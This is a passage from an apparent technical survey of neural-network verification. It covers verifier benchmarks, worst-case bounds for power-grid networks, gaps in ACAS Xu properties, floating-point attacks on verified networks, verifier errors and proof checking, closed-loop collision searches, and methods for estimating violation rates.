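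The networks range from about 100 adjustable constants to 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. In 2025, α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 questions about the 138-million-constant network, an image classifier, but only 125 of 200 about two small image transformers with at most 76,000 constants each. The benchmark's designers removed transformer questions that were easy to prove or refute, so 62.5% is not an estimate of the success rate on typical questions about such networks.

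The size of the region matters too. For image classifiers, a typical constraint requires the answer to stay the same when each pixel of one particular test image changes by a tiny amount. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but they are all close to that image, so proving such a constraint for 10,000 test images still leaves nearly all of the input domain uncovered. By contrast, the ACAS Xu constraints cover whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and another benchmark, cersyve, covers every state of a control system within given limits. The cersyve networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 constants.

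Even proofs about small neighbourhoods can take too long. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that their designer had specifically trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. Two of the classifiers used the same set of small colour images, with a permitted change of 2/255 of each pixel's full range:

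| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved correct for all permitted changes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The standard network has more proofs than the wide network, but it may not be more reliable, because the true order depends on the images for which the verifier timed out. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the share of images with proofs would rise to 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide network.

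### Test results and proved ceilings in a power grid

A verifier can also set an upper limit on how badly a network could break a constraint. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* for networks that help run electricity grids. Grid operators regularly solve an optimisation problem to find the cheapest way to meet demand within the limits on voltages, power lines and generators. A neural network can produce an approximate solution thousands of times faster, but its solution may break some of the limits.

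Giraud and colleagues' largest test grid has 793 buses, the connection points for generators, loads and lines. One type of network they studied takes the demand at all 503 loads and predicts the voltage at every bus. For each grid, they trained two versions. The first had a penalty for breaking limits on the training examples. The second also had a penalty for worst-case violations. During training, CROWN computed an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the entire range of demands, and the procedure tried to reduce the average of these bounds.

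They then tested both versions on 5,000 demand scenarios and recorded each network's largest violation. To find each network's ceiling, they used α,β-CROWN to check whether the violation could ever exceed a given threshold. If it proved that this was impossible, they lowered the ceiling to that threshold and tried a smaller one. If it found a counterexample or ran out of time, they tried a larger one. A timeout can therefore leave the ceiling too high, but never too low.

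The largest voltage violations, in multiples of the grid's nominal voltage ("per unit"), were:

| Grid | Test, ordinary training | Test, worst-case penalty | Ceiling, ordinary training | Ceiling, worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

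On the 793-bus grid, the network with ordinary training had a smaller violation on the test set than the network trained with the worst-case penalty (0.01 against 0.05), but a much higher upper bound on its violation (53.0 against 0.35). On the 118-bus and 300-bus grids, the network trained with the penalty did better on both measures.

The ceilings are upper bounds, and some are very loose. For the ordinary network, the lowest ceiling the verifier could prove within this grid's 300-second limit was a voltage error of 53 times the nominal value, but nobody found an input that caused an error that large. The network's true worst case lies between 0.01, which occurred in the test, and 53.0. For the other network, it lies between 0.05 and 0.35. Because these ranges overlap, the results do not show which network has the worse true maximum, but they do show that only the other network has a useful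 guarantee.

Part of the improvement may come from making the network easier to analyse, because training directly rewarded tight bounds. Another experiment confirms that loose bounds are a serious problem. Giraud and colleagues gradually narrowed the permitted demands from 60–100% of the maximum toward a single point at 80%. Nearly all the ceilings dropped almost to zero for networks that predict only the generator settings, but large ceilings remained for networks that predict every voltage, even when the range was tiny. The verifier has to calculate power and current from those voltages, and the squares and products in the formulas are hard to bound tightly.

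The test and the ceiling also cover different inputs. In the test scenarios, loads tend to rise and fall together, as they do in a real grid. The ceiling covers every combination within the permitted range, including ones very unlikely in practice. The rule for random tests lets us be 95% confident that fewer than 0.06% of scenarios drawn the same way would exceed the largest violation in the test. That figure might matter more to an operator who worries mainly about ordinary days, but an operator who must plan for unusual failures needs the ceiling.

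The worst-case penalty increased training time on the 793-bus grid from about 20 hours to 28. It also made the predictions match actual demand at individual buses less closely. For active power, the kind that does useful work, the average match fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling of 0.35 is still too high for most practical purposes.

The method did, however, produce a complete proof for the power line limits on the 57-bus grid. Neither network overloaded a line in any of the 5,000 test scenarios, so the test results showed no difference between them. The ceiling was 10.96 for the ordinary network and 0.00 for the network with the worst-case penalty, which means that no permitted demand can make the second network overload a line.

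## What a proof leaves uncovered

A proof that no permitted demand can overload a power line covers only overloads under permitted demands. It also depends on the verifier making no mistakes and on the computer running the network doing the same arithmetic as the verifier's model of it. When a network steers a vehicle, the whole journey may be unsafe even if each output obeys the rule that was proved.

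### Most inputs have no constraint

The ten properties specified for ACAS Xu leave most of its networks almost unconstrained. Properties 5 to 10 each apply to a single network, so at least 39 of the 45 networks are subject only to properties 1 to 4. Properties 1 and 2 cover the same 0.02% of the input domain, and properties 3 and 4 add almost nothing to that. One of these networks could be proved to satisfy all four and still give any advisory on the other 99.98% of inputs without violating the specification.

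A network can satisfy properties 1 to 4 and still be useless. Suppose a network gives the same scores at every input, with 400 for clear of conflict, 500 for weak left, and 300, 200 and 100 for the other turns. Clear of conflict never ranks last, so property 2 holds. It never ranks first either, so properties 3 and 4 hold. Property 1 only limits the size of a score, so rescaling the scores satisfies it. Weak left always has the highest score, so an aircraft that followed this network would keep turning left at 1.5 degrees per second and complete a circle every four minutes, whatever the intruder did.

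A large region doesn't guarantee a strong constraint either. Property 7 applies to practically every input of its network but allows three of the five advisories.

Engineers could write more constraints, but they would need to know which advisories are safe in each region. They could take the answers from the original lookup table, but a proof would then show only that the network copies the table, including any faults. Such faults are a real concern because earlier researchers found the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*.

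### Rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so it rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$. As a result, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In a network, such errors can make a margin negative when it is positive in exact arithmetic.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find inputs where this happens. They used image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the exact encoding described earlier. The constraint required the classifier to give the same answer for every image within a small distance of a starting image. Their method had three steps:

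1. Darken a starting image until the verifier can only just prove the constraint.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image with the smallest margin.
3. Change that image's pixels at random by tiny amounts, at most 0.0000002 at a time, until rounding errors make the margin negative.

The result is an image that the running network misclassifies, although the verifier had certified that no such image existed. Jia and Rinard ran the same network in several ways on CPUs and GPUs. Each way rounded differently and needed its own images to produce the error. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations around unaltered test images.

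These attacks work where the margin is almost zero, so one defence is to prove that the margin is larger than the rounding error. For example, if a verifier proves a margin of at least 0.01 and the rounding error can never exceed 0.0001, rounding cannot break the constraint. This defence requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, and a network's weights can make that error very large.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit floating-point rounding. One of their neurons adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{53}$ and subtracts it. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, this order gives the correct answer, 512. If the computer starts with $2^{53}$ and then adds the ones one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting $2^{53}$ leaves 0. Software often reorders sums to run faster, so the neuron's output can reveal how a computer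 is running the network. Other neurons can then use that output to switch the network to different behaviour.

Szász and colleagues added such switches to a classifier of handwritten digits. One version scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. On one graphics processor, another version scored 0.11% when it handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten.

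They then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the easiest of the three order-based switches, and four caught the second. None reliably caught the hardest one or the switch based on precision. The hardest order-based switch never went off in the eight environments they tested, so the precision switch is the more practical threat. Many of the verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations by rounding their bounds outward so that the bounds contain the real-number result, but the deployed network may produce a different result.

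Someone has to design these switches, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one. They matter most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to screen a network from an untrusted supplier. Smaller discrepancies occur even without an attacker. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes counterexamples that broke a constraint on one machine but not on another. When the organisers also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking a constraint, the number of answers marked wrong rose from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV and from 2 to 20 for CORA. Some of those answers may have been right, because a constraint that holds by less than a millionth still holds.

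Szász and colleagues explain what a verifier would need to solve the problem, but they do not offer one. If the deployed system always uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of operations, a verifier can follow the same steps and its bounds will cover the actual output. This consistency is probably more realistic for a small network on dedicated aircraft hardware than for a large one spread across many processors. Another option is to analyse the program that runs the network, including its arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies tools that do this and notes that earlier attempts had mixed results. It gives the example of a standard neuron function that never decreases in real numbers but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic.

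### Wrong verdicts and checkable proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the 2026 competition penalised as incorrect:

| Tool | All 3,373 questions | 186 ACAS Xu questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 46 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 0 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 0 |
| ACT | 10 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 1 | 0 |
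| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 |
| Five other tools | 0 | 0 |

The counts include both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's errors were probably mostly invalid counterexamples or missing ones, because it got no credit for finding any violation and its 46 penalties on ACAS Xu nearly match the 47 constraints that are actually false. It was also an early version of an unfinished tool.

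SobolBox made 55 errors in 2025 for a different reason. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports that the constraint holds if it finds no violation. Some of these searches missed a violation. Its developer describes such verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

A user can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but has no such check for a false proof. The competition detects a false proof only if another tool finds a violation, so some may have gone unnoticed. Networks with hidden counterexamples help catch them, and in 2026 these networks accounted for α,β-CROWN's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the best tools use similar methods and could share a mistake, as programs did in the 27-version experiment.

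*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reports that proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible. The alternative is to check each answer the verifier gives. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that writes out its proof as a tree of cases, which a much simpler program then checks.

The two-neuron network from the discussion of interval bounds shows what such a check involves. Its margin is $1 + h_1 - h_2$. Take the case where the first neuron is inactive, so $h_1 = 0$ and $x \le 0$. If the margin were zero or negative anywhere in this case, three inequalities would all hold there:

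$$1 - h_2 \le 0, \qquad h_2 - 0.75x - 0.75 \le 0, \qquad x \le 0.$$

The second inequality is the earlier straight-line bound on $h_2$. Adding the first two inequalities to 0.75 times the third gives $0.25 \le 0$, which is false, so this case contains no violation. The verifier had to find the right split and the multiplier 0.75, but the checker only has to confirm the inequalities, do the arithmetic, and repeat this for the other case. If a rounding error has led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the sum will not produce a contradiction and the checker will warn the user.

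The main drawback of proofs is their length, since a proof may need an enormous number of cases. If every true constraint had a reasonably short proof, the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, and whether they are is a major open question. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, on top of the work of writing and checking the proofs.

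The checker can have bugs too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) therefore builds one inside a theorem prover, a program that can also prove the checker correct, and replaces rounded numbers with exact ones. This makes the checker slower. Ladner and colleagues still describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even an exact proof about the real-number network would not fix the mismatch Szász and colleagues found, because the deployed network still rounds.

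### Collisions in the closed loop

Even a correct proof about a single advisory does not show that an aircraft will avoid a collision after following dozens of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested whole encounters by working backward from collisions. They made the task finite by rounding the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before giving them to the network. Their method then runs as follows:

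1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets according to position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing relative altitude. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points in that earlier region, and keep only those where a network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
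4. Repeat until no points are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range. In the second case, the rounded system has an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision.
5. Replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, use a finer grid and try again.

The method only runs the networks, so it needs no bounds on their neurons and works for networks of any size. Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory at once. The original networks still caused collisions, and the first usually turned up in less than a minute. The paper describes four:

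| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear. |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the network turned it back. |
| 964 | 1,198 | The network kept ordering right turns in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the collision. |
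| 111 | 390 | The network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn as the intruder crossed directly behind. |

The second encounter is the most worrying because there would have been no collision without the system. Proving all ten written constraints would not have ruled out this collision, because none of them applies at any point in the encounter. Properties 1 and 2 require a much faster aircraft, 3 and 4 an intruder straight ahead, and 5 and 6 an intruder on an almost exactly opposite heading. Properties 7 to 10 apply only when the aircraft are at different altitudes, and here they were level.

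The way the system represents angles probably caused the fourth collision. When an intruder crosses directly behind, its bearing jumps from −π to π, so two nearly identical situations lie at opposite ends of the input range. A proof that small changes in the bearing never change the advisory would not cover this jump.

The earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues had also produced near mid-air collisions, but they included sensor errors, so bad measurements rather than the networks could have caused a collision. Bak and Tran ran new simulations under their own ideal assumptions, drawing the starting conditions uniformly. For aircraft at the same altitude, each batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. For aircraft with changing relative altitude, the average was only 0.07 per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain no collisions.

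They ran 100 batches for each of the two situations, which makes 150 million encounters per situation, and still found nothing close to the extreme speeds that the backward method reached:

| Speed in a collision (feet per second) | 150 million simulations per situation | Backward method |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest own aircraft, same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Fastest own aircraft, changing altitude | 343 | 964 |
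| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 928 | 390 |

These rates do not measure how often such collisions would happen in flight, where speeds and courses are not uniformly distributed. Most of the simulated collisions involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder.

Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system has no collisions in part of the range, where the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft, and the proof would then cover the system that flies, under the same ideal assumptions.

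A closed-loop proof can also be too narrow. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two simplified systems safe, but for the horizontal one it fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds and proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, but these networks cause collisions at other speeds in the range.

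### A one-step rule that covers the whole encounter

A constraint on single decisions can guarantee safety for an unlimited time if it is the right constraint. Teuber and colleagues derive one from a control strategy that mathematicians have already proved safe. The strategy defines a region $I$ of situations that are still under control, and a set $A(s)$ of permitted actions for each situation $s$ in it. The existing proof shows that $I$ contains no collisions and that every permitted action keeps the system in $I$. The network then has to satisfy

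$$\text{for all } s \in I:\quad f(s) \in A(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is the action it chooses. If it does, a system that starts in $I$ stays there after the first decision, the second, and so on forever. The car from the earlier example, which is going too fast to stop before an obstacle, would already be outside $I$.

The constraint covers the whole of $I$, so it also does not leave most relevant inputs unconstrained. But it is complex. For an aircraft system, it involves curved boundaries and many alternative conditions, which most verifiers cannot handle. A direct translation could have produced up to 39 trillion separate questions, but Teuber and colleagues reduced them to about 19,000.

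They applied the method to networks that issue climb or descend advisories to a pilot, with an intruder in level flight. They tested eight cases, one for each previous advisory they considered. The two cases where the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were safe. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one example, the network's advisory changed from climb to descend, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later.

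Such a counterexample does not always mean that a collision would occur in practice, because the check includes every situation in $I$, even ones the network might never let the aircraft enter. But the method can find faults that don't show up in average performance. In another test, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, yet the analysis found it unsafe in large parts of the input space because of unlikely gusts.

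The guarantee depends on an accurate description of the physical world. The two safe results for aircraft assume that the intruder neither climbs nor descends. When Teuber and colleagues dropped that assumption, they found counterexamples in those two cases as well.

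## Measuring how much of the input space breaks a constraint

Teuber and colleagues found thousands of counterexample regions in most of the aircraft cases they checked, but thousands of tiny regions can still cover very little of the input space. An ordinary verifier provides even less information about the extent of a problem, because it stops at the first violation. The violation rate measures that extent as the share of the precondition region on which the network breaks the constraint.

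### Exact counting

Marzari and colleagues named the task of computing this rate #DNN-Verification. "DNN" stands for deep neural network, and "#" is the usual sign for a counting problem. The task is to find the size of the set of violations, the numerator in the formula for the violation rate. "Size" means volume, or the number of points if we round the inputs to a grid. The exact algorithm starts with the whole precondition region and needs a complete verifier:

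1. Check whether the piece contains a violation. If it doesn't, the piece adds nothing to the total.
2. If it does, check whether the piece also contains an input that obeys the constraint. If it doesn't, add the whole volume of the piece to the total.
3. If the piece contains both kinds of input, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, a "safe" score of $0.7 + x$ and an "unsafe" score of $2x$. "Safe" must always have the higher score. The margin is $0.7 - x$, so the network breaks the constraint whenever $x$ is above 0.7, and the true violation rate is 30%. Three rounds of splitting give:

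| Round | Newly settled piece | Still mixed | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 to 1 | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 is safe | 0.5 to 1 | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 to 1 is unsafe | 0.5 to 0.75 | 25% to 50% |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.625 is safe | 0.625 to 0.75 | 25% to 37.5% |

The mixed piece halves in every round but never disappears, because no cut falls exactly on 0.7. If we round the inputs to three decimal places, the algorithm finishes within ten rounds and counts 300 violations among 1,001 inputs.

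With one input, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a single point, so only one piece stays mixed. With five inputs, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface. After three halvings along every input, a boundary that runs straight across the region passes through at least 4,096 of the 32,768 pieces, and after ten halvings it passes through about a trillion.

Counting violations is also harder in theory than verification, which only has to determine whether one exists. Some networks encode logic puzzles, with exactly one violation for each solution, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. Marzari and colleagues used this link to prove that their counting problem is *#P-complete*, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Accepting a rough count doesn't necessarily make the problem easy, because an algorithm that always got within a factor of ten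 of the true count would still have to determine whether there are any violations, which is the original verification problem.

In experiments, the exact algorithm took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five inputs, including those of ACAS Xu. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, sped it up with linear bounds and by checking many pieces of the input space at once on a graphics processor. Their program, ProVe_SLR, can count violations for ACAS Xu networks but still takes hours.

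### Bounds that hold with a stated confidence

CountingProVe, the approximate method of Marzari and colleagues, saves time by counting violations exactly in a small piece of the region and scaling up the result. It looks for violations by random sampling and cuts the region so that about half of those it finds fall on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats. After $s$ cuts, it counts the violations in the remaining piece and multiplies by $2^s$. Each violation has a 50% chance of being kept at each cut, so the scaled count is correct on average even if the cuts are badly placed.

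A single run can still give an estimate that is far too high. The program multiplies the estimate by $2^{-\beta}$, which brings the chance of an overestimate down to at most $2^{-\beta}$. It repeats the procedure $t$ times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run was too high. The probability of that is at most $2^{-\beta t}$, or 0.8% with the values used ($\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$). Applying the same procedure to the inputs that obey the constraint gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

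CountingProVe computed lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs that violate property 2 in 34 ACAS Xu networks. Property 2 requires that the "clear of conflict" advisory not rank last. The bounds were 2.83 percentage points apart on average, and each network took about four hours.

ε-ProVe is much faster because it does without the exact count. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, designed it to list the safe parts of a region as well as measure them. It draws $n$ random inputs from a piece and computes the margin at each. If all the margins are positive, it labels the piece safe, and if all are negative, it labels it unsafe. Otherwise it splits the piece, down to a minimum width of ε. After $n$ passes, the confidence that at least a share $R$ of the piece is safe is

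$$1 - R^n.$$

The formula behind the $3/n$ bound applies to one piece at a time. For example, 6,905 passes give 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of the piece is safe, so a piece labelled safe can still contain violations. Each piece also adds another chance of error. To be 99.9% confident about 1,000 pieces at once, a tester would need about twice as many samples from each.

### Bounds that are certain

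Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use proofs instead of samples. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate, starting at 0% and 100%:

1. Select the undecided pieces with the highest probability.
2. Use CROWN's linear bounds to calculate a range for the margin on each piece.
3. If the whole range is negative, add the probability of the piece to the lower bound. If the whole range is positive, subtract it from the upper bound.
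4. Split the other pieces and repeat.

The true rate always lies between the two bounds, so the user can stop at any time. The method also doesn't need a complete verifier, because a loose margin range only delays a decision. Simple interval bounds on the one-input network show the effect. On a piece from $a$ to $b$, they put the margin between $0.7 + a - 2b$ and $0.7 + b - 2a$:

| Round | Violation rate, complete verifier | Violation rate, interval bounds |
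|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 25% to 50% | 0% to 75% |
| 3 | 25% to 37.5% | 12.5% to 50% |

Boetius and colleagues tested the method on property 2 with three ACAS Xu networks, drawing inputs uniformly from the precondition region. The first number in each network's name stands for the previous advisory, and the second stands for the time to loss of vertical separation.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact count |
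|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Within an hour, the bounds were less than 0.7 percentage points apart for all three networks. The exact counts come from ProVe_SLR, which took at least four and a half hours on more powerful hardware. The one-hour bounds don't overlap, so they are enough to rank the networks with certainty.

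Network 4,9 still had a lower bound of zero after a minute. To raise the bound, the algorithm must find a piece that is entirely unsafe, which takes longer when violations are rare. A search might find a single violating input much sooner. For a ReLU network, one input with a negative margin proves that the rate is above zero, because the scores change continuously and nearby inputs must violate the constraint too. It doesn't show how large the rate is.

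ε-ProVe took between 20 and 65 seconds on these networks and gave upper bounds of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%, with 99.9% confidence. For networks 4,3 and 5,8, the certain bounds were already tighter after ten seconds. Across 36 comparisons, however, the certain method gave a tighter bound in less time in only 13.

Plain random sampling would do better than either method if someone wants only the rate and can accept a small chance of error. With a true rate of 1.43%, a million random inputs would typically give a 99.9% upper bound of about 1.47%, and a computer can run an ACAS Xu network a million times in seconds. The slower methods' main advantage is that they also show where the network is safe or unsafe. The bounds of Boetius and colleagues also have no chance of sampling error, though their method does not account for rounding.

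*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, from April 2026, tries to place the cuts better. It samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe and uses them to build a decision tree. The tree divides the region into boxes, or "hulls", that follow the boundary more closely than repeated halving does. CROWN then checks each box, so the final bounds are still certain.

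On nine ACAS Xu networks, the hull method produced bounds 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart in 47 to 386 seconds. A basic branch-and-bound program that always halved the longest side did not finish within two hours. Boetius and colleagues instead estimate which cut would tighten the bounds most, so this result doesn't show that the hull method is faster than theirs.

The rates from the two studies are not comparable either, because the hull study used different networks and drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution. Its written definition of property 2 also forbids "clear of conflict" from ranking first rather than last.

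Networks with many inputs remain a serious problem. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the hull method's bounds were between 8 and 65 percentage points apart. The best ordinary verifiers partly avoid this problem by splitting on whether neurons are active, but that divides the input space into irregular pieces whose probability takes a lot of computation to calculate. *BaB-prob* (2025) nevertheless applies neuron splitting to probabilities.

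### How many random tests would have found a violation

The exact rates make it possible to calculate how many tests would have revealed the violations of property 2. Its precondition covers the top 7.92% of the distance range, the top 5% of the range for one's own speed and the bottom 5% of the range for the intruder's speed. Multiplying these gives 0.0198% of the whole input domain. For network 4,3, a uniformly random input from the whole domain therefore violates the property with probability

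$$0.0143 \times 0.000198 \approx 0.0000028.$$

The numbers of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one violation are:

| Network | Tests inside the precondition region | Tests over the whole domain | Chance that 5,000 whole-domain tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 208 | 1.06 million | 98.6% |
| 4,9 | 1,996 | 10.1 million | 99.9% |
| 5,8 | 135 | 688,000 | 97.8% |

The 5,000-point test sets in the ACAS Xu correction experiment were therefore very unlikely to include a violation for any one of these networks. A few hundred points from the right region would probably have been enough to find violations in two of them.

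The CountingProVe intervals can be used to estimate how many violations of property 2 the test sets in that experiment contained, which the accuracy scores could not show. Adding up the lower and upper bounds separately for the 34 networks gives an expected total of 0.4 to 1.3 violations among their 170,000 test points. If the intervals are correct, there was a 27% to 69% chance that the test sets contained none.

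### Estimating very small rates

Ten million tests are manageable for a small network, but some rates are far lower. Physicists faced a similar problem in the middle of the twentieth century, when they wanted to estimate how rarely a particle gets through a barrier. In 1951, Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described *multi-level splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks:

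1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and calculate the margin at each.
2. Keep the 10% with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as the new limit.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that takes its margin above the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the limit reaches zero, where violations begin.

Each round reduces the estimated probability by a factor of ten. If violations have a probability of one in a billion, the program needs about nine rounds. With 1,000 moves per copy, that takes about 90 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need three billion runs for a 95% chance of finding even one violation, and far more to estimate the rate accurately.

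Webb and colleagues tried both methods on 500 constraints for the vehicle-collision network, 172 of which the network violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight, even with ten billion inputs per constraint. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

They also tracked the violation rate of a digit classifier during retraining that made it resistant to small changes in its images. The training covered changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also made errors rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, the error rate began rising again after about 20 passes through the training data.

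Splitting gives an estimate, not a certain bound, and the estimate can be biased if the copies don't move far enough from one another. Splitting also relies on the margin to guide it toward violations. If the spike network's spike were a thousand times narrower, 10,000 random inputs would almost certainly all land on the flat part, where every margin is 1, so splitting couldn't rank them. The program also needs a stopping threshold, because it would otherwise run forever on a constraint that always holds. In the digit experiment, it treated any probability below about $10^{-109}$ as zero.

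### What the rate depends on

Network 4,3 violates property 2 on 1.43% of the precondition region but only 0.00028% of the whole domain. An engineer could lower the violation rate by widening the precondition to include more safe inputs, without changing the network.

Even a uniform distribution depends on how the engineer describes the inputs. ACAS Xu uses the distance and bearing of the intruder. If both are uniformly random, half of the intruders are within half the maximum distance, but if their positions are spread evenly over the surrounding area, only a quarter are. The same network can therefore have a different violation rate under each description.

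The method of Boetius and colleagues can handle many non-uniform distributions, as long as it can calculate the probability of each box, so an engineer could use a model of real encounters. Its bounds are certain only for the distribution the engineer supplies, so a poor model of air traffic would give a misleading violation rate.

A tiny violation rate can matter if the network makes many decisions. At ten inputs per second, a violation probability of one in a million means an average of one violation every 28 hours. Violations can be more frequent in closed loop if its advisories steer the aircraft toward inputs where the network fails.

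The rate of violations matters even less if someone is deliberately looking for them. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one counterexample, which may lie in a region too improbable for their method to find. They suggest that the distance to the nearest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are.

A violation rate also counts every violation equally, however severe. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes grading violations by severity. A robot that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign still recognizes the sign as safety-critical and can slow down. Mistaking the same sign for a speed limit is more dangerous. A network that rarely makes the second mistake could be less safe than one that often makes the first.

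## Whether corrections hold beyond the inputs they were fitted to

To remove constraint violations from a network, engineers usually start with particular violations that a search or a verifier has found, and change the network until it behaves correctly at those inputs. This correction may leave other violations in place or create new ones.

### The counterexample loop

The most common procedure alternates between finding violations and removing them:

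1. Look for inputs where the network breaks the constraint. If there are none, stop.
2. Change the weights so that the network obeys the constraint at every violation found so far, at the lowest possible cost in performance.
3. Go back to step 1.

If step 1 uses a sound and complete verifier and the loop stops, the constraint holds on the whole region. If step 2 also always finds the best weights for its list of violations, the final weights are the best that satisfy the constraint. Any weights that satisfy it on the whole region also satisfy it at the listed inputs, so they cannot perform better than the ones step 2 found.

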